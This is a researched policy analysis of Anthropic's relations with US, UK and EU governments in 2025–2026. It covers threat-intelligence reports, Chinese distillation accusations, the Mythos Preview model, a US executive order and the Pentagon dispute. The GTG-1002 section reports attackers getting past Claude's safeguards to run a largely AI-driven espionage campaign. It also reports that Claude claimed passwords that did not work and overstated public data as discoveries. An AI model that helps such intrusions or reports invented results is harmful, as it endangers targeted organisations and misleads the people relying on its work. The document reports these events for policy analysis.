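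The AI Act also does not seem to have made developers unwilling to work with EU bodies, since OpenAI was subject to the same law and gave ENISA its models sooner than Anthropic did. OpenAI's move also weakened Anthropic's position, because officials who can use a rival's model have less reason to accept Anthropic's conditions.

Anthropic had the most bargaining power when officials wanted something they had no right to demand. Commission officials crossed the Atlantic to ask for Mythos, and Anthropic could decide whether to offer it, to whom and on what terms. It has much less power when it receives a binding request for information. It can dispute the request's scope or challenge a decision in court. It can also keep a model out of Europe, but it would then give up customers in one of the world's largest markets.

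In both the UK and the EU, a leading model got Anthropic the attention of senior officials. But it did not give the company full control over access to the model, because the US government could interrupt an arrangement that Anthropic and a European authority had agreed or were close to agreeing. A right to access under EU law would not necessarily solve this, since Brussels could order Anthropic to provide a model while Washington ordered the company to withhold it.

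## What do governments learn from Anthropic's threat-intelligence reports?

Government testers measure what a model could do for an attacker. Anthropic can also see what attackers ask Claude to do, because every conversation with Claude runs through systems the company operates or can monitor. Since March 2025, it has published some of what it finds in threat-intelligence reports, which describe how hostile actors used its models and how it responded. Officials have learned from these reports about operations they might otherwise have missed, but outsiders often cannot check the details. Government action has followed Anthropic's claims most closely on the copying of American models by Chinese laboratories, but Congress was already worried about that.

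### How a report comes about

An investigation can begin when Anthropic's software flags an account or its Threat Intelligence team goes looking for abuse. The team examines the activity, searches for connected accounts and tries to work out who controls them. Anthropic then bans the accounts, adjusts its safeguards and, when it thinks it appropriate, alerts victims, authorities and other companies. Some cases later appear in a public report. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its cases as the most notable and novel the company had found, so they cannot show how common any kind of misuse is.

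Only a company that runs a model can do the first part of this work, which is finding misuse in users' conversations with the model. A security firm may find malicious software on a victim's computer, but it does not see the conversation in which the attacker wrote it. A government can demand records, but it first has to know whose to ask for. Once the evidence has been found, a good analyst outside the company can also interpret and publish it.

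Most threat-intelligence work depends more on having many users than on having the best model. The 2026 report covers abuse of Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and except for one case of model copying, none of it involved the more capable Fable or Mythos. A popular company slightly behind the frontier could have caught many of the same people. Having a leading model matters more for detecting copying, because rivals have the most to gain from copying the leaders. Anthropic can't see what people do after they switch to another company's model.

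### The cases since 2025

In its first report, Anthropic described a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas on social media. The second report (Anthropic, 2025) came out in August and dealt mostly with crime, including romance scams, stolen payment cards and false identities. One criminal had used Claude in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations.

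In June 2026, Anthropic took a more statistical approach. It analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year, and classified what their owners did using a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous actors now stood out for how well they coordinated AI tools rather than for their technical skill. GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026) reports that some of the results also appeared in Verizon's annual report on data breaches. However, the 832 were the cases Anthropic knew most about, so they may not represent the other accounts it banned.

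The September 2026 report contains the most of interest to governments. In one case, a Russian-speaking group used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group stole drone technology and targeted the messages of former senior Ukrainian officials. Anthropic said its attribution was consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russian foreign intelligence. Microsoft had described part of the same campaign in July, so in this case other investigators could compare its evidence with Anthropic's.

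Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in adversarial countries and found about 35 biology research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. In one of the more worrying cases, a user spent about an hour drafting a grant application for work at a state-associated laboratory on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Claude helped because the research could serve medicine as well as weapons. Anthropic did not treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat, but it argued that AI providers would keep gaining visibility that "even governments" lack.

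That is plausible, and an intelligence agency would probably want to know about a foreign laboratory's plans before the laboratory publishes anything. Anthropic then argued that developers can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users. This may be right, but it also suits companies that keep their models closed, as Anthropic does.

### GTG-1002

The best-known case involves GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group it identified as Chinese and state-sponsored. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the group in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified authorities and affected organisations, and published the report in November.

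The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. It considered the case important because people had done so little of the work. It estimated that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and believed this was the first documented cyberattack conducted at scale largely without human intervention.

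That figure is easy to misread because people chose the targets, approved each move to a more serious stage of the attack, and decided what data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours before a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step, which was the most important decision. Anthropic based its estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests but did not publish the calculation, so nobody else can reproduce it.

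Claude was also unreliable. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic said this remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Can anyone check it?

Security researchers quickly objected. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces other defenders can look for in their own systems. Without them, a company that suspected it was a victim could not use the report to find out. Anthropic said the group had relied overwhelmingly on common open-source tools, which may have left fewer distinctive traces. But Anthropic had also identified accounts and infrastructure, and published no details of either.

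The attribution is just as hard to assess. Anthropic gave no public evidence that the attackers were Chinese or that a government sponsored them. Investigators often withhold such evidence to avoid teaching attackers how they were caught, and Anthropic may have given more to the authorities. But its report names no agency that confirmed the attribution. The House hearing that December shows that lawmakers were interested, but not that anyone had verified the attribution.

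Critics also pointed to Anthropic's commercial interests. Describing Claude as doing the work of a team of hackers advertises its abilities, and Anthropic ended the report by urging security teams to try using AI, which it sells, for defence. When Senator Chris Murphy called for urgent regulation in response to the report, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him. LeCun also had a commercial interest, since Meta competed with Anthropic and released open models.

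Anthropic had anticipated some of this. In the report, it acknowledged that it could see only how Claude was used. It also addressed why anyone should keep releasing models that can be misused in this way, arguing that defenders need the same abilities and that its own investigators had used Claude to analyse the attack. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its shorter summary, which had said that the attackers made thousands of requests per second. They had made thousands of requests, often several per second. The error greatly overstated the speed of the attack, and readers had to rely on Anthropic for every number.

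Still, a purely promotional report would be unlikely to reveal that hackers got past Claude's safeguards or that Claude invented results. Anthropic probably did find a serious operation, but readers mostly have to take its word for exactly how autonomous the operation was and what role the Chinese government played.

The company's later reports are easier to check. In September 2026, it published web domains and a network address from a dating-app scam in which Claude posed as more than 4,700 invented people. Other companies can use these details to look for the same operators, though they don't help anyone verify GTG-1002.

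### Where the government knew more

Anthropic needed the government's knowledge about nuclear weapons. A company has to know which facts would help someone build a weapon to decide whether an answer about nuclear physics is dangerous, and many of those facts are secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has that information.

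NNSA specialists began testing Claude for nuclear risks in 2024. They later gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier. In August 2025, it announced that the classifier had been 96% accurate in preliminary tests and was already monitoring Claude. The tests used artificial conversations, which may be easier to classify than real ones.

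Under this arrangement, the NNSA did not have to give Anthropic its weapons secrets, and Anthropic did not have to give the NNSA its users' conversations for the tests. Anthropic also planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute doubted how much the government's testing could establish. If Claude's training data contained no sensitive nuclear information, she argued, failing to extract any would be little evidence that the tests were thorough. Her objection challenges the claim that Claude is safe more than the claim that the partnership was useful. But the partnership is weak evidence that Anthropic influences government, because the NNSA provided most of the expertise and the product that changed was Claude.

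### Accusations that Chinese laboratories copied Claude

Anthropic's most politically useful disclosures have concerned distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distill their own models, but *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and the companies allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

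Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, as Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of illicitly accessing its AI* (2026) reported, and by September it had named seven companies. These are its counts of the exchanges with Claude that it attributed to each:

| Company | February 2026 report | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
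| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

The counts cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to which company copied most. They also don't measure how much the copying improved any model.

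In September, Anthropic said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. One customer, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of one person. Another customer was working with data from a Russian agency associated with the defence ministry, and exposed live passwords to a government database. If Anthropic's account is right, it obtained intelligence about two foreign states because its model was good enough for competitors to resell. Few organisations without a leading model could have done so.

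Anthropic said it had identified the companies in February through network addresses, information attached to requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic explained its reasoning better than it had in the GTG-1002 report, but outsiders still cannot inspect the records.

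Reuters found independent evidence that the general practice is widespread. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which showed Chinese firms and universities using American models to prepare training material. The investigation, carried by the Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, also noted that distillation is not illegal and cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. The documents support Anthropic's broad claim but do not confirm its numbers or the alleged fraud.

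Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation was a standard technique, though they were open to acting where it amounted to theft. PC Gamer reported that China's embassy had earlier called similar White House claims "pure slander". Anthropic also alleged false identities, stolen credentials and breaches of its terms, so its complaint does not depend on distillation being wrong in general.

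### Does copying strengthen the case for chip controls?

Anthropic used the February accusation to defend American export controls on chips, which it already supported. Some people saw the rapid progress of Chinese models as a sign that the controls had failed. Anthropic replied that this progress depended significantly on capabilities taken from American models, and that distillation on this scale also required advanced chips. It concluded that distillation strengthened the case for the controls.

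The same facts can also support putting less emphasis on chip restrictions. Reuters reported that distillation could reduce Chinese developers' reliance on American technology and undercut the restrictions. If a laboratory can get much of the benefit of a large training run by training on Claude's answers, denying it chips achieves less than Anthropic hopes. Governments might do better to concentrate on fraudulent accounts and the services that resell access. The central question is how much computing power distillation saves, which can't be determined from Anthropic's counts of exchanges.

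### What officials did with the accusations

Lawmakers were worried about distillation before Anthropic accused anyone of it. In 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP concluded that DeepSeek had very likely used unlawful distillation to create its model. OpenAI had been drawing attention to the problem since early that year, and Google published evidence in February 2026. Anthropic joined an existing campaign and added names and numbers.

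On 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would require the government to identify companies that copy American models and would authorise sanctions against them. Executives from OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they had detected such copying from China, ASIS International reported. The next day, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent agencies a memo that accused mostly Chinese groups of industrial-scale copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He promised to share information with American companies. The Next Web noted that the memo was not a binding regulation and announced no sanctions.

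Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* says the State Department then reportedly told diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had named in February. The match suggests officials were using Anthropic's findings, although the White House said the government had its own information. The article also described the public debate up to then as based on disclosures by the companies that had been copied. Officials who depend on such disclosures risk what scholars call information capture, even when every disclosure is true.

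By September, the government was making its own detailed accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six firms, one of which, StepFun, is not on Anthropic's list. It does not name Xiaomi or SenseTime, which Anthropic had accused. The agencies also alleged that Moonshot had taken significant data from Claude Fable 5, while Anthropic's account of Moonshot mainly concerns Opus. These differences make it unlikely that the agencies simply repeated Anthropic's report.

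Although the advisory is an official source independent of Anthropic, it also contains an error. It lists models that DeepSeek supposedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were not released until August and September 2025.

The US government has issued warnings more readily than penalties. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reported that the White House held off putting DeepSeek on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, to avoid raising tensions before a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies whose copying amounted to theft. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government had still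 not listed any company over distillation by mid-October. In November, Washington announced tighter limits on China's access to chips, but the timing alone doesn't show that Anthropic's reports influenced the decision.

Later that month, two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese AI models. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) lists frontier developers, classified briefings, company records and the September advisory among the investigation's sources. Some of these may overlap, because a developer that briefs Congress may also have supplied evidence to the agencies, so several citations could lead back to one company's records.

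The committees avoided that problem in one case by citing a government assessment alongside a company's warning. An American developer, which they did not name, had reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. NIST had found the model to be the most capable at hacking of any with public weights. That finding did not prove that Zhipu had matched Mythos Preview, but it gave Congress a reason other than a competitor's word to take the warning seriously.

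## Did Anthropic's 2026 models and warnings change US policy?

In early 2026, Anthropic had little reason to expect the Trump administration to listen to it. The administration opposed most AI regulation and had blacklisted the company over a dispute with the Pentagon. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too dangerous for general release. Eight weeks later, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary government review of such models. Mythos Preview very probably prompted the order, but officials responded more to its capabilities than to Anthropic's advice, and a rival's model would probably have prompted the government to act within months. The safety accord that Trump and six companies signed in September is harder to credit to Anthropic, and it is not legally binding.

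### A model held back

On 7 April, Anthropic said its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, nearly all of them without human guidance. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use of it.

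These claims were easier to check than Anthropic's earlier account of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The maintainers of both projects had fixed the flaws before the announcement. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint of the details, so that others could later confirm what it had known in April. UK AISI's tests soon supported much of what Anthropic said about the model's hacking ability.

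### Officials who disliked Anthropic wanted its model

Within ten days, federal agencies were asking whether they could use Mythos Preview. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was negotiating terms with Anthropic even though the Pentagon was still in court defending its blacklisting of the company. The Energy and Treasury departments help protect the electricity grid and the financial system, and the model could show them where both were vulnerable. One administration official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic. Another accused the company of "fear tactics" and said it was using the model "to find friendly ears in the government" and was succeeding.

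On 17 April, Amodei went to the White House to see Susie Wiles, the chief of staff. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive" and promised similar talks with other AI companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026). Trump said "I have no idea" when reporters asked him about the meeting.

David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in late March, was a prominent critic of Anthropic. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) quoted him telling podcast listeners to always ask whether an Anthropic warning was a tactic, but adding that this one was "more on the real side". He reasoned that models good at writing code would also be good at finding faults in it. Sacks therefore accepted the warning without trusting the company behind it, which is good evidence that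 the capability itself was persuasive.

Officials' new interest in Mythos also led them to restrict Anthropic. In late April, the White House opposed giving more companies access to the model, even as it worked on a way for federal agencies to adopt it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. Anthropic continued its briefings, and on 7 and 8 May it advised the chief information officers of federal agencies on defending their systems against models like Mythos. Later that month, it briefed members of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026).

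### The cancelled signing

In early May, the New York Times reported that the administration was considering a formal government review of new AI models before release. According to Alberto (2026) in *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, the newspaper called the plan a "stark reversal" and said officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on it. Less than a year earlier, Trump had compared AI to a "beautiful baby" that the government should let thrive.

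Officials disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one the Food and Drug Administration uses for medicines. Wiles rebuked him on social media, saying Trump was not in the business of "picking winners and losers" (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). The Commerce Department was also competing with the intelligence agencies for control of testing.

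Under the resulting draft order, companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI both indicated support for the plan. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said he feared the order would get in the way of America's lead over China.

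Sacks had phoned the president that morning, warning that voluntary review could become licensing in practice and that a later administration might make it compulsory. Earlier in the week, he had reportedly indicated that he would not oppose the plan. Semafor reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies also build advanced models, helped persuade the White House to call off the signing. Building frontier models may have helped all these companies get a hearing, but it did not determine which side they took.

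Trump signed a revised order in private on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR found only two notable differences from the May draft. The new order cut the period of early government access from 90 days to 30 and gave the Commerce Secretary a formal role in consultations. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, wrote that Sacks may have won the battle to delay the order but had "lost the war".

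### What the order required, and what Anthropic wanted

Most of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns the government's own defences. Trump gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening federal computer systems. The Treasury had the same deadline to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

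Section 3 deals with AI developers. Agencies had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that would let developers:

- ask the government whether a model in development was covered;
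- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners, who would get the model early so that they could improve the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period comes before a limited release to selected organisations, like the one Anthropic had just carried out through Glasswing. The public release could be much later.

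The order binds agencies but requires nothing of AI companies. Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. That wording was already in the May draft, so it was not a concession to Sacks. Senator Bernie Sanders welcomed Trump's recognition that AI was a threat but complained that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", California Insider reported.

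Anthropic asked for much more in its Advanced AI Framework, which it also published in June. The main differences between the order and the proposals in Anthropic (2026) are:

| | Executive order of 2 June | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and have over $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
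| Risks | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates research in ways that worsen the other three |
| Testing | Voluntary government access | Compulsory testing by the developer and regular review by an independent evaluator |
| Publication | No duty on developers | Test results, safety frameworks and a risk report at least every six months |
| Penalties | None for developers that stay out | Fines that rise with repeated violations and with worldwide revenue |
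| Dangerous models | No new power to block them | Several options for blocking or deterring their deployment |

Anthropic was less definite about the last of these. Under its stricter options, an agency could stop a company from deploying more models until it corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Under a weaker option, the agency would have to persuade a court first. Anthropic also suggested barring the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. The agency could act only after a specific failure, such as a missing evaluation, or after the company's own assessment or an independent evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe.

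The order offered the government a set period to examine a model before other outsiders received it. Anthropic's list of developers' duties included no such period, so the order is not simply a weaker version of Anthropic's proposal. Officials had also settled the order's main terms by 21 May, before the framework came out, although Anthropic may have shared its ideas privately.

Mythos Preview also seems to have changed Anthropic's own position. In June 2025, Jack Clark told Congress that it was "too early" for compulsory third-party checks. A year later, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* cited the flaws Mythos had found as a sign of how fast AI was advancing and argued that requiring companies to be transparent was no longer enough.

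### Why did the administration change course?

The contents of the order suggest that the model's hacking ability was the main reason for it. Anthropic had been warning about biological weapons since 2023 and had also warned about losing control of AI, but the order covers neither. In its summary, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) stressed that models could find unknown flaws, write working attacks, and carry out complex operations with little human help. If Anthropic's wider view of AI had persuaded officials, they would probably have written a broader order.

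Some of the details also resemble Glasswing. Under both, selected organisations get a powerful model early so that they can repair their defences. In April, Anthropic had also suggested that an independent body linking companies and government might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects, and the Treasury's clearinghouse would do some of that work. But these were fairly obvious responses to the sudden discovery of many new flaws, and the ideas could have come from others. Frazier and a former White House adviser, Dean Ball, had also proposed a period for officials to "kick the tires" of new models, and CAISI was already testing models before release.

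Sacks's departure probably made the order easier to write, and according to Alberto, the New York Times named it as a factor. But it doesn't explain why officials wanted an order. Even from outside the government, Sacks was powerful enough to get the signing cancelled, but Trump signed a very similar text 12 days later.

Public opinion is another plausible cause. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. The institute published the result on 22 May, after officials had finished the draft, but Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked for mandatory testing a few days earlier. This pressure may have convinced Trump that signing the order was politically safe. However, Kahn described voters as worried about jobs,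 education, children's mental health and data centres, none of which the order addresses.

The strongest reason to doubt that Anthropic was essential is that OpenAI was close behind. Kahn reported that by late May, tests by OpenAI and UK AISI had shown that GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos. In April, Clark had said that Mythos was not a "special model" and that other companies would have similar systems within a few months. The government would therefore have faced the same problem in 2026 even if Anthropic had never built Mythos.

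Anthropic most likely affected when the government acted, and perhaps how. According to Kahn, officials scrutinised Anthropic's expansion of Glasswing more closely than OpenAI's expansion of access to GPT-5.5. This suggests that Anthropic influenced their reaction by withholding its model and publicising the danger, though they may just have been more suspicious of Anthropic. Either way, a frontier model prompted the government to act when three years of warnings had not. A research group might have raised the same fears, but it could not have shown officials the flaws.

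### Was Mythos a lobbying tool?

Alberto argues that Anthropic used Mythos to lobby for government oversight. He points out that Anthropic could have withheld the model without publicising it, and that doing both made the company look responsible while advertising its lead. The danger could convince investors that Anthropic was ahead and give officials a reason to regulate its competitors. Anthropic also cited Mythos in a May paper on China that argued for tighter export controls and faster government adoption of American AI.

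Other evidence supports part of this. The official who complained about "friendly ears" clearly thought Anthropic was using the model politically. Anthropic had to tell software makers about the flaws to get them fixed, but it did not have to publish benchmark scores showing how far Mythos surpassed its previous model. It also had a direct commercial interest, because once the free use ran out, Glasswing participants would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

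There is still good evidence of the danger, because software makers fixed real flaws and British testers confirmed much of the model's ability. Alberto doesn't claim that Anthropic invented the danger. Officials had good reason to act on the finding even if Anthropic had selfish reasons for promoting it.

The claim that the order gave Anthropic a commercial advantage is less convincing. Alberto believes that developers who submit their models will become "trusted partners" and that the rest will have second-class status. Under the order, though, the trusted partners are the organisations that receive a model early, not the developers that submit one. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government issued the export-control directive that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, which Anthropic is unlikely to have lobbied for.

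Frazier and Rozenshtein also warned that the order could distort competition, because officials who help choose who gets a model early, and use a secret test to decide which models are covered, can favour some companies over others. They still thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Rozenshtein may have a conflict of interest, because his biography in *Scaling Laws*, by Rozenshtein, Frazier and Kraus, lists him as a member of Anthropic's technical staff. His biography in the May article did not mention the company.

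### A call to slow down

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate internationally, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators regardless of what other companies did. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the general aim and promised to match that commitment.

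Altman's pledge is good evidence that Anthropic can influence a rival, because he promised the same unusual measure just after Anthropic adopted it. However, OpenAI also had its own reasons, since its agents had recently been involved in a series of hacks. The effect on the pace of development was more modest. According to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), both companies took steps to slow their work on advanced models but continued to release new ones. They said they intended to slow development, not stop it.

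The government's first reaction was hostile. Within two days, Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). On 23 September, Amodei and Altman briefed the UN Security Council about AI's risks, the Associated Press reported. The invitation shows how much access the two companies had, but it is weak evidence of Anthropic's influence in particular, since its main competitor was also invited.

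Amodei dined privately with Trump on 27 September. Hours earlier, Trump had summed up his view of AI as "Let's go and let's win" (Constantin, *Let's go and let's win*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) noted that Trump had rejected the safeguards Amodei wanted.

### The accord of 29 September

Two days after the dinner, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes it as a one-page document with no enforceable federal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies agreed to have internal controls, an internal safety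 team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to check that they fix any problems.

The promise of independent audits is the closest match to Anthropic's requests. But in June, Anthropic had wanted evaluators to publish their findings and the law to require evaluations and punish companies that skipped them. The accord also includes nothing like Amodei's plan to coordinate the pace of development. Musk and Zuckerberg had opposed even the voluntary review in May, yet their companies signed the accord, which suggests they did not expect it to constrain them much.

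Amodei also got some of the international cooperation he had asked for. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to start a dialogue on superintelligence and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. But the two governments had resumed official talks on AI in May, four months before the essay, so Amodei could at most have encouraged a process already under way.

Open Magazine reported in *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) that officials were considering whether to make the accord binding. Two months later, it was still voluntary. On 30 November, Amodei welcomed the accord but proposed five legal rules for the most advanced models. Besides compulsory testing, the rules would require companies to assess the risks of training and using models internally, give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve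 future ones. The fifth rule would let the government block the training or deployment of a model whose abilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Anthropic's June framework had covered only deployment.

InfoCom reported that Anthropic planned to try out the waiting period itself, but for only 14 days. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met with a "chilly reception" outside the company. They may do better after January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress.

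On 3 December, White House officials met the signatories' representatives to set dates for carrying out the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The White House said that by the same January date they "will aim to" have independent board committees review their compliance.

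## Why did the US government restrict Anthropic in 2026?

The US government restricted Anthropic twice in 2026. In February, the Pentagon moved to blacklist the company because it would not let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. In June, the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to two new models after researchers found a way around the safeguards on one of them. In both cases, officials would have had less reason to act if Anthropic's models had been weaker. But anger at the company's public criticism probably explains why the Pentagon's response was so severe.

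### Claude inside the military

*US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis of the dispute for Congress by Harris and Cho, cites Anthropic's claim that in June 2024 it became the first company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks. Defence and intelligence agencies reportedly used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret work. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Three other American AI companies received contracts worth up to the same amount.

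Selling to a government gives a company a different kind of access from advising it. Officials who consult Anthropic about a bill can easily ignore its advice, but an agency that has built Claude into its work needs Anthropic to keep supplying it. A supplier can also write limits into its contract. If the Pentagon accepted terms that ruled out autonomous weapons, Anthropic didn't have to convince it that they were dangerous. But the government also has more power over a supplier than over an adviser. It can cancel the contract, demand new terms, or use procurement law to stop other contractors from using the product.

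According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms. It could not see what military users asked Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

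### What each side wanted

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put similar wording into every contract for AI services, so the demand applied to other companies too. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

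Amodei explained Anthropic's position in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be legal and still do great harm. He told Michael that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing the military.

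Here Anthropic applied its usual argument for being at the frontier to a contract. The argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance, because a developer knows a lot about when its model makes mistakes. How far a government should watch its citizens is mostly a question of rights, and a civil-liberties lawyer could have made the same case about surveillance.

The Pentagon's main objection was to a supplier having a say in military decisions. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and that none would ever hold a veto over it. Michael later claimed that Anthropic had said at a December meeting that officials would need to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits.

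Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that press reports in the court record identify the operation as the January 2026 capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The record does not show what worried the executive, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that Anthropic did not object to that use.

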